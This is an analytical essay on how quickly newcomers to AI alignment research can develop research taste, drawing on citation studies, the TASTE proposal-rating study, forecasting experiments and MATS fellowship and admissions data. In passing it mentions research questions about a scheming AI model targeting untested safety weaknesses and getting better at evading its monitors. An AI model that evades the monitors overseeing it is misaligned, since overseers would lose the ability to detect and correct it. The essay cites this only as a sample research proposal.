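| True success rate | Outcomes needed | Time at three experiments a week | Time at two project choices a year |
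|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | about a year | 76.5 years |
| 70% | 37 | about 12 weeks | 18.5 years |
| 80% | 15 | 5 weeks | 7.5 years |

The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives slightly larger numbers in the last row. Still, a six-month crisis would allow perhaps one choice of project and 78 experiments, enough experiments to reveal a success rate of about 64%.

A short track record can easily mislead. A researcher who makes ten project choices in five years, each with a 50% chance of being right, has a 38% chance of being right at least six times. Even specialists have poor intuitions about sample size. In 1969, Kahneman and a colleague asked expert statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for realistic studies. The statisticians chose badly when they relied on intuition, although they knew the relevant rules.

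The table assumes that outcomes are independent, which makes experiments look like a faster way to learn than they are. Ten experiments in one project share data, code and assumptions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation within such a group were 0.2, the researcher would need 2.8 times as many outcomes, and the one year in the first row would become nearly three years. Tactical taste would still develop far faster than strategic taste, but it would take longer than a few weeks.

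Detecting skill is also different from acquiring it. A researcher can improve after a single failure, long before any statistical test would show the improvement, and Nanda emphasises that each outcome holds more information than whether the project succeeded. In a careful review, a researcher can ask whether a project failed because of bad luck, bad execution or bad judgment. Even if such a review made every project as informative as ten simple outcomes, a researcher completing two projects a year would still need more than seven years to accumulate the equivalent of 153 outcomes.

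So researchers can hardly build strategic taste mainly from the results of their own projects, and have to get much of it from other people's decisions and from explicit reasoning about the field. Mentors have an advantage because they see the results of many projects. Nanda has supervised 20 or more papers, which would be enough to reveal a success rate of around 80% if each paper clearly showed whether its problem was a good choice. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had mostly been lucky, and that people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members. In such a field, even a leading researcher may have seen few projects reach the point where the choice of problem can be judged.

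### Ways to learn faster

Nanda suggests several exercises that give learners more feedback or help them learn more from the feedback they have. Most rely on a mentor. In one, the learner writes down questions before a meeting and predicts the mentor's answers. In another, the learner lists at least 20 research ideas, scores each out of ten, compares the scores with the mentor's, and asks about the large differences. Scoring 20 ideas this way gives the learner as many comparisons in an hour as choosing two projects a year would give in ten years.

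The comparisons show only whether the learner agrees with the mentor. If the mentor favors elegant but useless projects, the learner will learn to favor them too, and Nanda cautions that many mentors have poor research taste. The value of the exercise therefore depends on how well experienced safety researchers judge ideas, how much they agree with one another, and how many hours they can spare.

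Learners can also practise on published papers, which are almost unlimited and require no mentor. The learner reads the introduction, then predicts the methods and main results before reading on. Nanda also recommends trying to reconstruct why the researchers made each choice. But most published papers describe projects that succeeded, so a learner who always predicts success will usually be right and will learn nothing about recognising a doomed project. A laboratory could correct for this by including its own abandoned projects in the exercise.

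Researchers who keep a log of what they expect and why cannot later persuade themselves that they saw the result coming. The log makes each outcome more informative, while short projects provide more outcomes, since someone who finishes one every week chooses 50 projects a year. But short projects mostly teach people to recognise a good one-week project, and a direction worth three years may look unpromising after a week.

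Nanda recommends all of these from experience and cites no trials. The nearest tests come from other subjects. Hogarth and a colleague had people watch simulated outcomes of probability problems, one after another. Hogarth and colleagues report that people then gave quite accurate answers to questions they typically get wrong. This shows that artificial feedback can improve judgment, but the simulation had the correct odds built in, and nobody knows the correct odds for alignment projects.

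A study of nurses comes closer to how a mentor passes on taste. Some nurses in newborn intensive care could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found cues, some not in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed these, and the researchers turned the cues into a training course that spread widely. Kahneman and Klein describe this as a success, but give no figures on whether trained nurses caught more infections.

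They also favour the "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. It builds on a finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. A premortem could help a surge team notice a weak project at the start, but that would improve one decision and may not improve anybody's taste.

Testing Nanda's exercises would not be especially hard. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research with known results to measure how well AI agents, or non-experts working with them, handle difficult judgments. An organisation could do the same with newcomers by having half of them practise predicting a mentor's answers for a month, then asking everyone to predict the results of finished experiments they had not seen.

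### Scientists whose impact did not grow

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. If taste keeps growing for years and helps scientists do important work, their later papers should have more impact than their early ones, but the study found little sign of this.

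The average impact of successful physicists' papers rose over the years, but their higher output could explain this without any growth in ability. They published more each year, and when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, leaving the dates unchanged, the same rise appeared.

Their model treats the impact of a paper, c, as the product of two numbers:

c = Q × p

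p stands for the potential of the project, which varies by luck and follows the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to the scientist and stays constant. To estimate it, Sinatra and colleagues average the natural logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract the average logarithm of p, which is 0.92, and take the exponential of the result. Three papers with 5, 10 and 40 citations would give a Q of about 5. Because of the logarithms, one very highly cited paper raises Q only a little. Among three physicists who had each published about 100 papers, Q ranged from 1.49 to 9.99.

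They then checked whether Q was constant by calculating it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of the scientists, the difference was no larger than shuffling the papers would produce. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the model also fitted careers in other creative fields, where the biggest hit was again equally likely to come at any point.

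This is evidence against the idea that scientists keep improving their strategic taste throughout a career, at least by enough to show in citations. It is much weaker evidence about the early years, which matter most for a newcomer. In a career of 50 papers, the first half contains 25, so a scientist could learn a great deal over the first five and barely change the average for that half. The main sample also excludes scientists who quit early, perhaps because their taste never developed.

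A student's first papers may also reflect a supervisor's taste. If a supervisor chooses the problems at the start and the scientist chooses equally good ones 20 years later, Q stays the same even though the scientist's own judgment has improved greatly. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any individual collaborator made little difference to Q. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a student can absorb a supervisor's choice of direction and carry it into papers written with others.

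The model cannot separate skill at choosing problems from skill at execution, so the fact that p follows the same distribution for all scientists does not show that they choose problems equally well. A scientist who always picked problems with twice the potential would have twice the citations on every paper, which would appear in the model as a higher Q. Good execution, a prestigious university or a popular subject would also raise Q. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know where the differences in Q come from.

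These findings may not reflect ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model of random citation could explain them. In models of this kind, scientists copy many of their references from other papers, so a paper that gets a few citations by luck tends to attract more.

Other research has found changes within careers that a constant Q misses. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) concludes that the model captures differences between people but does not fully describe how one person's impact varies over time. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that academics generally produce fewer highly cited papers after getting tenure, both in number and as a share of their work. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) found that in long physics and computer science careers,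 the most innovative paper came earlier than chance would predict. None of these changes looks like the slow, steady growth that Nanda's account might suggest, although a scientist's taste could improve while time, energy or willingness to take risks declined.

Even if Q is stable, alignment organisations would rarely find it practical to pick people with good records instead of training taste. Estimating Q with an error below 10% takes about 20 papers, and each paper needs ten years to collect its citations. A record from another field is available sooner, but the pivot penalty found by Hill and colleagues suggests that it would overstate how well a person will do after moving to alignment.

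## How well experienced researchers judge proposals and predict results

Asking researchers which proposals or planned experiments are better, or what the results will be, tests their judgment faster than waiting for citations.

A test of researchers' judgment can measure agreement (how often they share a view) or accuracy (how often the view proves right). The claim that taste takes years to learn needs evidence of accuracy, because researchers can agree and still be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether.

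Agreement still sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose two researchers each choose between the same two proposals, and one proposal really is better. Whenever they choose differently, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share a of such pairs, their average accuracy cannot be higher than

a + (1 − a) / 2 = (1 + a) / 2

They reach this ceiling only if they are right every time they agree. They could also be wrong every time they agree, so high agreement guarantees nothing. In the simplest case between these extremes, both are right with the same probability, p, and their errors are independent. Then

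a = p² + (1 − p)²

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about proposals in their field. They recruited ten people from MATS and from Constellation, an independent research centre, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Anyone who thinks taste takes years to develop would still consider some of them newcomers.

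Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Most of the questions came from projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a safety system when a scheming model would target the weaknesses nobody had tested. Claude proposed measuring whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors after seeing records of its earlier encounters with them.

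Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced alignment researcher) and rated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the agreement rates, assuming that one proposal in each pair really is better.

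| Judgments compared | Agreement | Comparisons | Highest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 | 76.5% | 62% |
| Confident, before discussion | 59% | 70 | 79.5% | 71% |
| Confident, after discussion | 68% | 58 | 84% | 80% |
| Confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 | 91.5% | 91% |

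At first, the researchers agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%. Discussion helped only where researchers also felt confident, and the 68% agreement there has a margin of error of at least 12 points because it rests on 58 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that the conversations did more than cancel out random errors.

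Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals, including many written for different questions. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was confident after discussion. The team estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures are for clear cases, so a mentor choosing between two decent proposals should expect less agreement.

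Most of the answers also come from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, while four supplied none. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them the estimated agreement drops to about 70%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, and uncertainty about how well a proposal answered its question caused 5%. Surge staff could avoid many of these errors by reading carefully and asking someone what others have tried.

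Differences in judgment caused a larger share. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. For example, one researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty, and they left the disagreement unresolved. The remaining 19% had other causes.

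Baig and colleagues report each person's agreement with the others, which ranged from 45% to 61% before discussion. They don't report how much experience each person had, so readers can't check whether the longer-serving researchers agreed with one another more than the recent arrivals did, as they might have if taste grows with experience.

Nobody carried out the proposals, either. Experiments could have settled many of the disagreements about facts and shown whose expectations were better. Without outcomes, the ten judges could all be wrong about which methods will work on future models and still score perfectly. They might well share mistakes, because they came from closely connected communities and were asked to judge as mentors in Anthropic's fellowship would. Anyone unfamiliar with that style of research was told to look through Anthropic's alignment blog first.

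The result still matters for borrowed taste, because a newcomer who asks one mentor for a quick verdict on two ideas could easily get the opposite answer from another mentor.

### How models scored

A model that could predict what senior researchers prefer might give surge staff some of the feedback that mentors have no time to give. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and few did clearly better than chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order means little. The newest model tested dates from July 2026, so the scores may already understate what current models can do.

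Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned as long as it could. When it could see the original questions, it was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. It seems to have rewarded proposals for answering the question, contrary to the instructions for judges. Hiding the question raised its score on those 18 pairs from 31% to 47%.

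The gap between the models' 60% and the researchers' 77% overstates how far behind the models are, because the researchers discussed each proposal with a colleague before giving their final scores and the models did not.

### Predicting which idea works

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately researchers predict results, using pairs of ideas that conference papers had already tested, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model. The better idea was the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers who work on language models judged 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment, with five people judging each pair. About two thirds of them had published on the topic they judged, and each judgment took nine minutes on average.

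The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Chance alone could move this figure by about 15 points in either direction, so the experts may have had some skill. But if five people were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 68% of the time, well above the 48.9% observed.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the best performer on each topic, and these five people together were right 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that a few experts have taste, because picking the best of five after seeing the results tends to give a good score even by chance. If all five guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

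The experts' individual votes matched the majority 75% of the time. But each person's vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only a little more than chance, much as the researchers in TASTE did before discussion, and the answers they agreed on were no more likely to be right.

A model did better than the experts, which suggests that such results are at least partly predictable. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older ideas with known outcomes and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The system was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that after similar training, even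 small models can match or beat leading ones at such forecasts.

The fine-tuned model's success suggests that AI research contains the regular cues that Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition needs, and that the experts had not learned them. No human researcher sees the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons, as the model did in training. Background knowledge also seems to matter, because the same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%. The model may also have learned regularities in how people write papers. Wen and colleagues tested hundreds of possible shortcuts and found that the model did not depend heavily on most of them, but they could not rule out that possibility. The model was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, though with so few pairs this could be chance.

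The experts may have had an unusually hard test. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their own system did worse on them than on the other pairs. Every pair also came from a published paper, so the experts had no chance to reject ideas that fail in the first week of work.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed project ideas from proposal to result. In an earlier study, they had collected ideas from researchers and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert reviewers had scored them without knowing their source. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

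| Source of idea | Effectiveness, before and after | Overall score, before and after | Correlation between overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (19 ideas) | 4.83, 4.78 | 4.60, 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas) | 6.00, 4.13 | 5.38, 3.41 | −0.09 |

All scores are out of ten. A correlation of one would mean that the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and a correlation of zero would mean that they did not help predict them. Because the study covered so few of the researchers' ideas, the true correlation for those ideas could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.6. Reviewers also score differently, which makes any real relationship look weaker. The study therefore cannot show that early ratings are worthless, but it gives no sign that they are very useful.

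The study gives stronger evidence that the early reviewers made a systematic error. They clearly preferred the model's ideas to the researchers' ideas, but the scores of the model's ideas fell much further after the experiments. The researchers' ideas then scored slightly higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

The reviewers' comments help explain what went wrong. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once reviewers saw the results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that hardly improved on simple ones.

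Some problems were visible in the proposals from the start. One of the model's ideas called for native speakers of several languages to judge the output, which was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The researcher who ran the project replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Another proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. A careful engineer without much strategic taste might have caught either problem in an afternoon. Such cases account for little of the gap, however. When Si and colleagues removed all six ideas in which automatic scoring had replaced human judges, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

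All the ideas were about prompting (how to word instructions to a language model), and the proposers had kept them small enough to finish in three months. Ratings might be more informative for projects that differ more in ambition.

### Whether seniority helps

Neither study compares senior researchers with junior ones. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) made that comparison in economics and psychology. They paid nearly 10,000 people on an online platform to score points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the motivation across 18 versions of the task. Some people earned a few cents per hundred points, others raised money for charity, and others learned how well people before them had done. DellaVigna and Pope then gave 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the results of the other 15.

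Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. Frequently cited academics did no better than others. Having published on the kind of motivation in question did not help, nor did having used the same platform for research.

Academics have all passed through similar selection, which could hide a real effect of expertise, because a correlation weakens when researchers measure it only among people already selected on one of the two variables (range restriction). But DellaVigna and Pope also collected predictions from undergraduates, business students, PhD students and workers from the platform, who had not all passed through that selection. The academics were better than the undergraduates, business students and online workers at predicting how many points people would score. They were no better than any of these three groups at ranking the 15 versions from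 least to most effective, and the PhD students were better at it than the academics.

Ranking is closer to what a research leader does when choosing between projects, because the leader needs to know which experiment to run first and rarely needs to know the exact size of an effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) later reused the forecasts and reached the conclusion in its title.

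The academics did not expect these results. When DellaVigna and Pope asked them who would forecast well, the academics predicted that highly cited colleagues would be more accurate and PhD students less accurate. Surge staff who choose a mentor by reputation could make the same mistake.

Accuracy in forecasting one version of the task was a better guide. That version paid four cents per hundred points, and forecasters could estimate its effect from the three results they had seen. People who came close tended to forecast the rest more accurately. The link was strong among students and online workers but modest among academics. DellaVigna and Pope combined such signs to identify the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who outperformed the academics by 15%.

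Pooling forecasts helped even more. The academics' average forecast beat 96% of the individual academics, and averaging five people's forecasts brought much of the benefit. Majority votes in the study by Wen and colleagues brought no such gain. Pooling cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot add knowledge that nobody in the group has. An organisation that wanted to rely on a committee's taste would first have to check whether its members could predict results at all.

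### What short tests leave out

Defenders of research taste can reply that nobody chooses a research direction in nine minutes from a written summary. A mentor can ask what the student has already tried, look at the raw data, suggest a small pilot and change course a week later. Taste may consist largely of knowing which question to ask next. DellaVigna and Pope similarly note that experts who deliberate or run pilot studies may give more valuable forecasts than the experts in their study did. They add that their task was artificial and that academics might have an advantage where knowledge of markets or institutions matters.

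The evidence is mixed on whether more time would help. In TASTE, confident researchers agreed more after a few minutes of conversation. But academics who spent longer on DellaVigna and Pope's survey were hardly more accurate than those who finished in under ten minutes. Neither result is good evidence of how much a week of questions and pilot experiments would help.

Researchers may also show taste mainly by rejecting bad ideas. Conference reviewers had already filtered the ideas that Wen and colleagues used, and a model had filtered the proposals in TASTE. Experienced researchers could be excellent at recognising hopeless projects yet unable to predict which of two publishable ideas will score higher.

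Another objection is that higher benchmark scores don't make an alignment project worth doing. A method can score highest on every benchmark without reducing the risk that motivated it, and a failed experiment can be useful because it shows that a whole direction is a dead end. The outcome studies come closest to testing tactical taste and barely test strategic taste, which supposedly takes longest to learn.

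These replies are reasonable explanations of why the tests might have missed senior researchers' taste, but they aren't evidence that it exists. A fairer test would give experienced researchers and newcomers a day with the same unfinished project, let them ask questions and run a pilot, and compare their forecasts with the eventual results. The short tests may be more realistic for a crisis than for ordinary research, because in a crisis a senior researcher with dozens of newcomers waiting for decisions might have only ten minutes for each.

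### How much taste might vary

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, divides AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Selection includes interpreting the results, so it resembles taste as Nanda defines it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best researchers at an AI company have about three times the taste of the median researcher.

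If this means that the best researcher's experiments produce three times as much progress as a median researcher's, then moving surge staff from a median researcher's ideas to the best researcher's would add as much progress as tripling the number of staff.

The forecast draws on surveys of AI researchers and its developers' own reasoning. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. That same month, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) announced a revised model, which treats taste as growing roughly exponentially with a researcher's distance above the median. One reader discussing the model used a factor of 3.7 for three standard deviations, close to the original threefold gap. To check the exponential shape within the human range, the developers had a survey with only 12 responses, which they urged readers to treat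 with great caution.

A threefold gap is hard to reconcile with the experts' poor results on pairs of ideas, but it is possible. If exactly one idea in each pair works, even a perfect judge finds only twice as many working ideas as someone tossing a coin. The gap can be larger when a researcher chooses from a long list or when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. With one good idea among ten, a perfect judge would pick it ten times as often as someone choosing at random. Researchers also have to think of ideas before choosing between them, and none of these tests measured how good the experts' own ideas were.

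The threefold estimate concerns research that makes AI systems more capable, where a company can often learn from a small training run whether an idea helped. It may not apply to alignment research, where such clear feedback is harder to get.

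## What fellowship and hiring data show about the two skills

Finding out whether taste grows more slowly than execution skill requires data on how newcomers change, which tests of experienced researchers cannot provide. MATS collected some data of this kind in the winter of 2023–24, when 63 fellows worked with mentors for about ten weeks. MATS asked the fellows to rate their own skills out of ten at the beginning and end, and mentors rated them on the same scales halfway through.

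### Ten weeks of self-rated growth

| Skill | Average gain, by fellows' own ratings | Average rating from mentors, halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth of knowledge | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 7.0 |

Breadth meant understanding what the major alignment organisations work on. Theory of change meant having a worked-out view of how one's research would reduce the risks from AI.

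At face value, these figures count against the idea that taste takes years to develop. On the taste scale, a fellow at 5 could tell when a project was stuck but might not find a better direction, while a fellow at 8 could typically find fruitful directions independently. At 1.35 points every ten weeks, a fellow would get from 5 to 8 in about 22 weeks, less than the length of a six-month crisis. But nobody checked the ratings against the fellows' actual decisions, and people who have just spent ten weeks on a programme have some motive to believe that it improved them.

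Fellows could also underestimate their improvement. Some rated themselves lower at the end than at the start, and MATS thought they might have realised that they had understood less than they supposed. Learning research taste probably involves many such realisations. A fellow who discovers that three favourite ideas were hopeless has better judgment than before, but may well rate it lower.

The gap between technical depth and taste is only 0.18 points. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each skill and a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.4 points with the 56 fellows who answered the final survey. The scales also differ. A 10 meant world class for technical depth but ready to lead a research team for taste, so a one-point gain in depth may take far more or far less learning than a one-point gain in taste.

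The fellows were also unusually strong programmers when they arrived. MATS had screened some applicants with the CodeSignal programming test, and 40% of the fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. People who already code very well have little room to improve in ten weeks. Surge staff with weaker skills might gain much more in execution in that time, while their taste grew no faster than the fellows'. The survey therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim about speed.

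The mentors rated each fellow only once, so their ratings cannot show growth. The ratings suggest that mentors thought the fellows' taste was nearly as good as their technical skill, which is surprising if taste takes years to develop. MATS looks for taste in applicants, so some fellows may have arrived with it. Mentors had also usually helped shape the projects, and mentors will tend to see good taste in fellows who are working on the mentors' own ideas.

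Mentors were more cautious about what the fellows could do next. They thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% could found a new research organisation. Founders need money and management skills as well as taste, but the figures fit the view that many newcomers can produce publishable work before they can set a research direction.

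### An unsigned analysis of admissions

Admissions records can help show whether the two skills are distinct, because applicants take tests and mentors later rate those who get in. The fullest set of figures comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis generated on 10 May 2026 to help plan the next round of admissions. It looks like a working document, with notes on software bugs and some conclusions that do not match its tables. According to its overview, applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. But the table in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, one of the analysis's 31 parts, gives 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts. Each figure is based on fewer than 70 fellows. In groups that small, three to five irrelevant facts about each person would explain about 5 to 10% of the variation by chance.

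MATS treats the skills as distinct. Its website lists research taste and technical implementation as the two things its standardised tests assess in applicants for experimental work. This doesn't show whether people's results on such tests support the distinction.

### What the coding test predicted

Coding scores predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. The analysis measures how well the scores predicted admission using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose two admitted applicants scored 580 and 520, and three rejected applicants scored 550, 500 and 480. The admitted applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1.

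The figures in MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* cover three successive cohorts.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The AUCs are weak evidence that coding ability matters for research, because the people choosing fellows could see the scores. If reviewers believed that coding ability mattered, the scores would have predicted admission even if that belief was wrong.

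Mentors also rated "research execution" on its own, and coding scores did not predict that rating either (the correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04). Because the coding test did not predict execution, its results cannot show that taste is different from execution.

### How selection hides a correlation

The coding test might have predicted mentors' ratings if MATS had admitted everyone, because range restriction weakens correlations among people who have already been selected. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among fellows as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, then the correlation among fellows is

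r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 and the spread shrinks to 40%. Then

r′ = (0.4 × 0.30) / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0144) ≈ 0.12

With a 5% false-positive rate, a study would need about 500 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this weak. The three cohorts together had 198.

If MATS had selected on coding scores alone and taken the top tenth of applicants, the spread would have shrunk to roughly 40%. MATS also weighed many other things, so the spread probably shrank less, and the correlation should have weakened less than in the example. But the average correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Range restriction in coding scores can explain a weak positive correlation, but it doesn't easily explain one that is zero or slightly negative.

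Selection on several qualities at once could explain this. Someone with a mediocre coding score gets into MATS only by being impressive in some other way, such as having published good papers or thought hard about AI risk. The weaker programmers among those admitted will therefore tend to be stronger in other respects, and mentors may rate them just as highly. Coding scores were negatively correlated with mentors' ratings of "mission alignment" in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if MATS had accepted some weaker programmers because they cared a great deal about safety.

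The ratings also varied little, so there was little for any test to predict. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating in each of four cohorts was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten, and about half the fellows in each cohort fell within a band less than two points wide. MATS takes the stable average as a sign that changes in the selection process did not make fellows much better. But mentors may compare fellows with one another and give a typical one about 7, in which case the average would stay the same even if the fellows improved.

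These results give a surge organisation little reason to ignore coding ability. MATS had already turned away most of the weak programmers, so its data cannot show how they would have done. The results suggest that once all candidates can program well, ranking them by coding score is of little use.

### What the research-taste test measured

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS also tried to test taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario involving nanobots. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), an applicant's account of the following round, describes a similar test that took about 90 minutes. The applicant spent most of that time thinking of hypotheses about a fictional situation and deciding which to follow up first. This mainly tests tactical taste, and a test that short can't show whether someone would choose a good three-year research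 programme.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model scored their applications, and mentors then ranked the applicants who had got through and wanted to work with them. Of the 791 applicants for experimental work who reached the mentors, 393 took the taste test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the test predicted, with an AUC of 0.63, whether at least one mentor's group would rank an applicant. The application score predicted this about equally well for the same people, with an AUC of 0.62. Mentors ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

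The test may be somewhat better than its AUC suggests. MATS suspected 24 people of misusing AI tools to answer it. They had high scores, but mentors ranked only three of them, so including them probably lowers the AUC. But mentors seem to have known about the suspected cheating, so they may have known the other results too. If they did, the test could have predicted their choices because they used the scores to choose, as with the coding scores.

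The correlation between the taste test and the application score was only 0.03, which seems to show that taste is separate from everything else MATS looks for in an application. A rough check also suggests that the two measures pick up different things, at least among these applicants. Two unrelated measures with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62 should give an AUC of about 0.68 when combined, and MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 0.67, although the improvement over the application score alone could still be due to chance.

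But only 35% of the application score comes from technical execution, so the score is not a measure of execution skill alone. Half comes from "research skills" and the rest from soft skills. If the taste test measures research judgment and the application score captures research skills, the two should correlate at least modestly. They barely correlate, so the test may not measure taste, or the language model's scores may not measure research skill.

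Range restriction could hide part of the relationship here too. With 393 people, the true correlation could easily be 0.13. If it is, the correlation in the whole pool might be about 0.25, because taking the best 600 of 2,200 applicants would roughly halve the spread of application scores. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports another effect of selection in the same data. For experimental work, the application score predicts mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants, but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. Some of that drop is artificial, because applicants with low scores mostly never got the chance to impress a mentor.

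An unreliable test would also produce a low correlation, since luck on the day does not correlate with anything. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives a way to check this, because the taste test has two parts and their scores correlate at 0.64. A standard formula for combining two halves of a test estimates the reliability of the whole as

(2 × 0.64) / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.78

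where 1 would mean no random error. That is respectable for a test of this length. It does not guarantee that the same person would do well on a different scenario, because both parts concern the same one. Still, random error in the taste test is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.03.

A better benchmark for the figure is how strongly two tests of the same skill correlate among these applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own five-hour research-engineering task for some of the applicants, and 87 completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that scores on this task correlated with coding-test scores at just 0.15, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.36. Both tests measure execution. If they correlate this weakly among people who have passed several rounds of selection, a low correlation between a taste test and an application score is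 poor evidence that taste and execution are separate skills.

MATS also had reviewers grade the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. Writing a good plan should draw on strategic taste more than a 90-minute test does. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. Planning research may be different from doing it. But noisy grades would also produce weak correlations, and the TASTE study found that reviewers of research proposals often disagree with one another.

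### Mentors who rate everything alike

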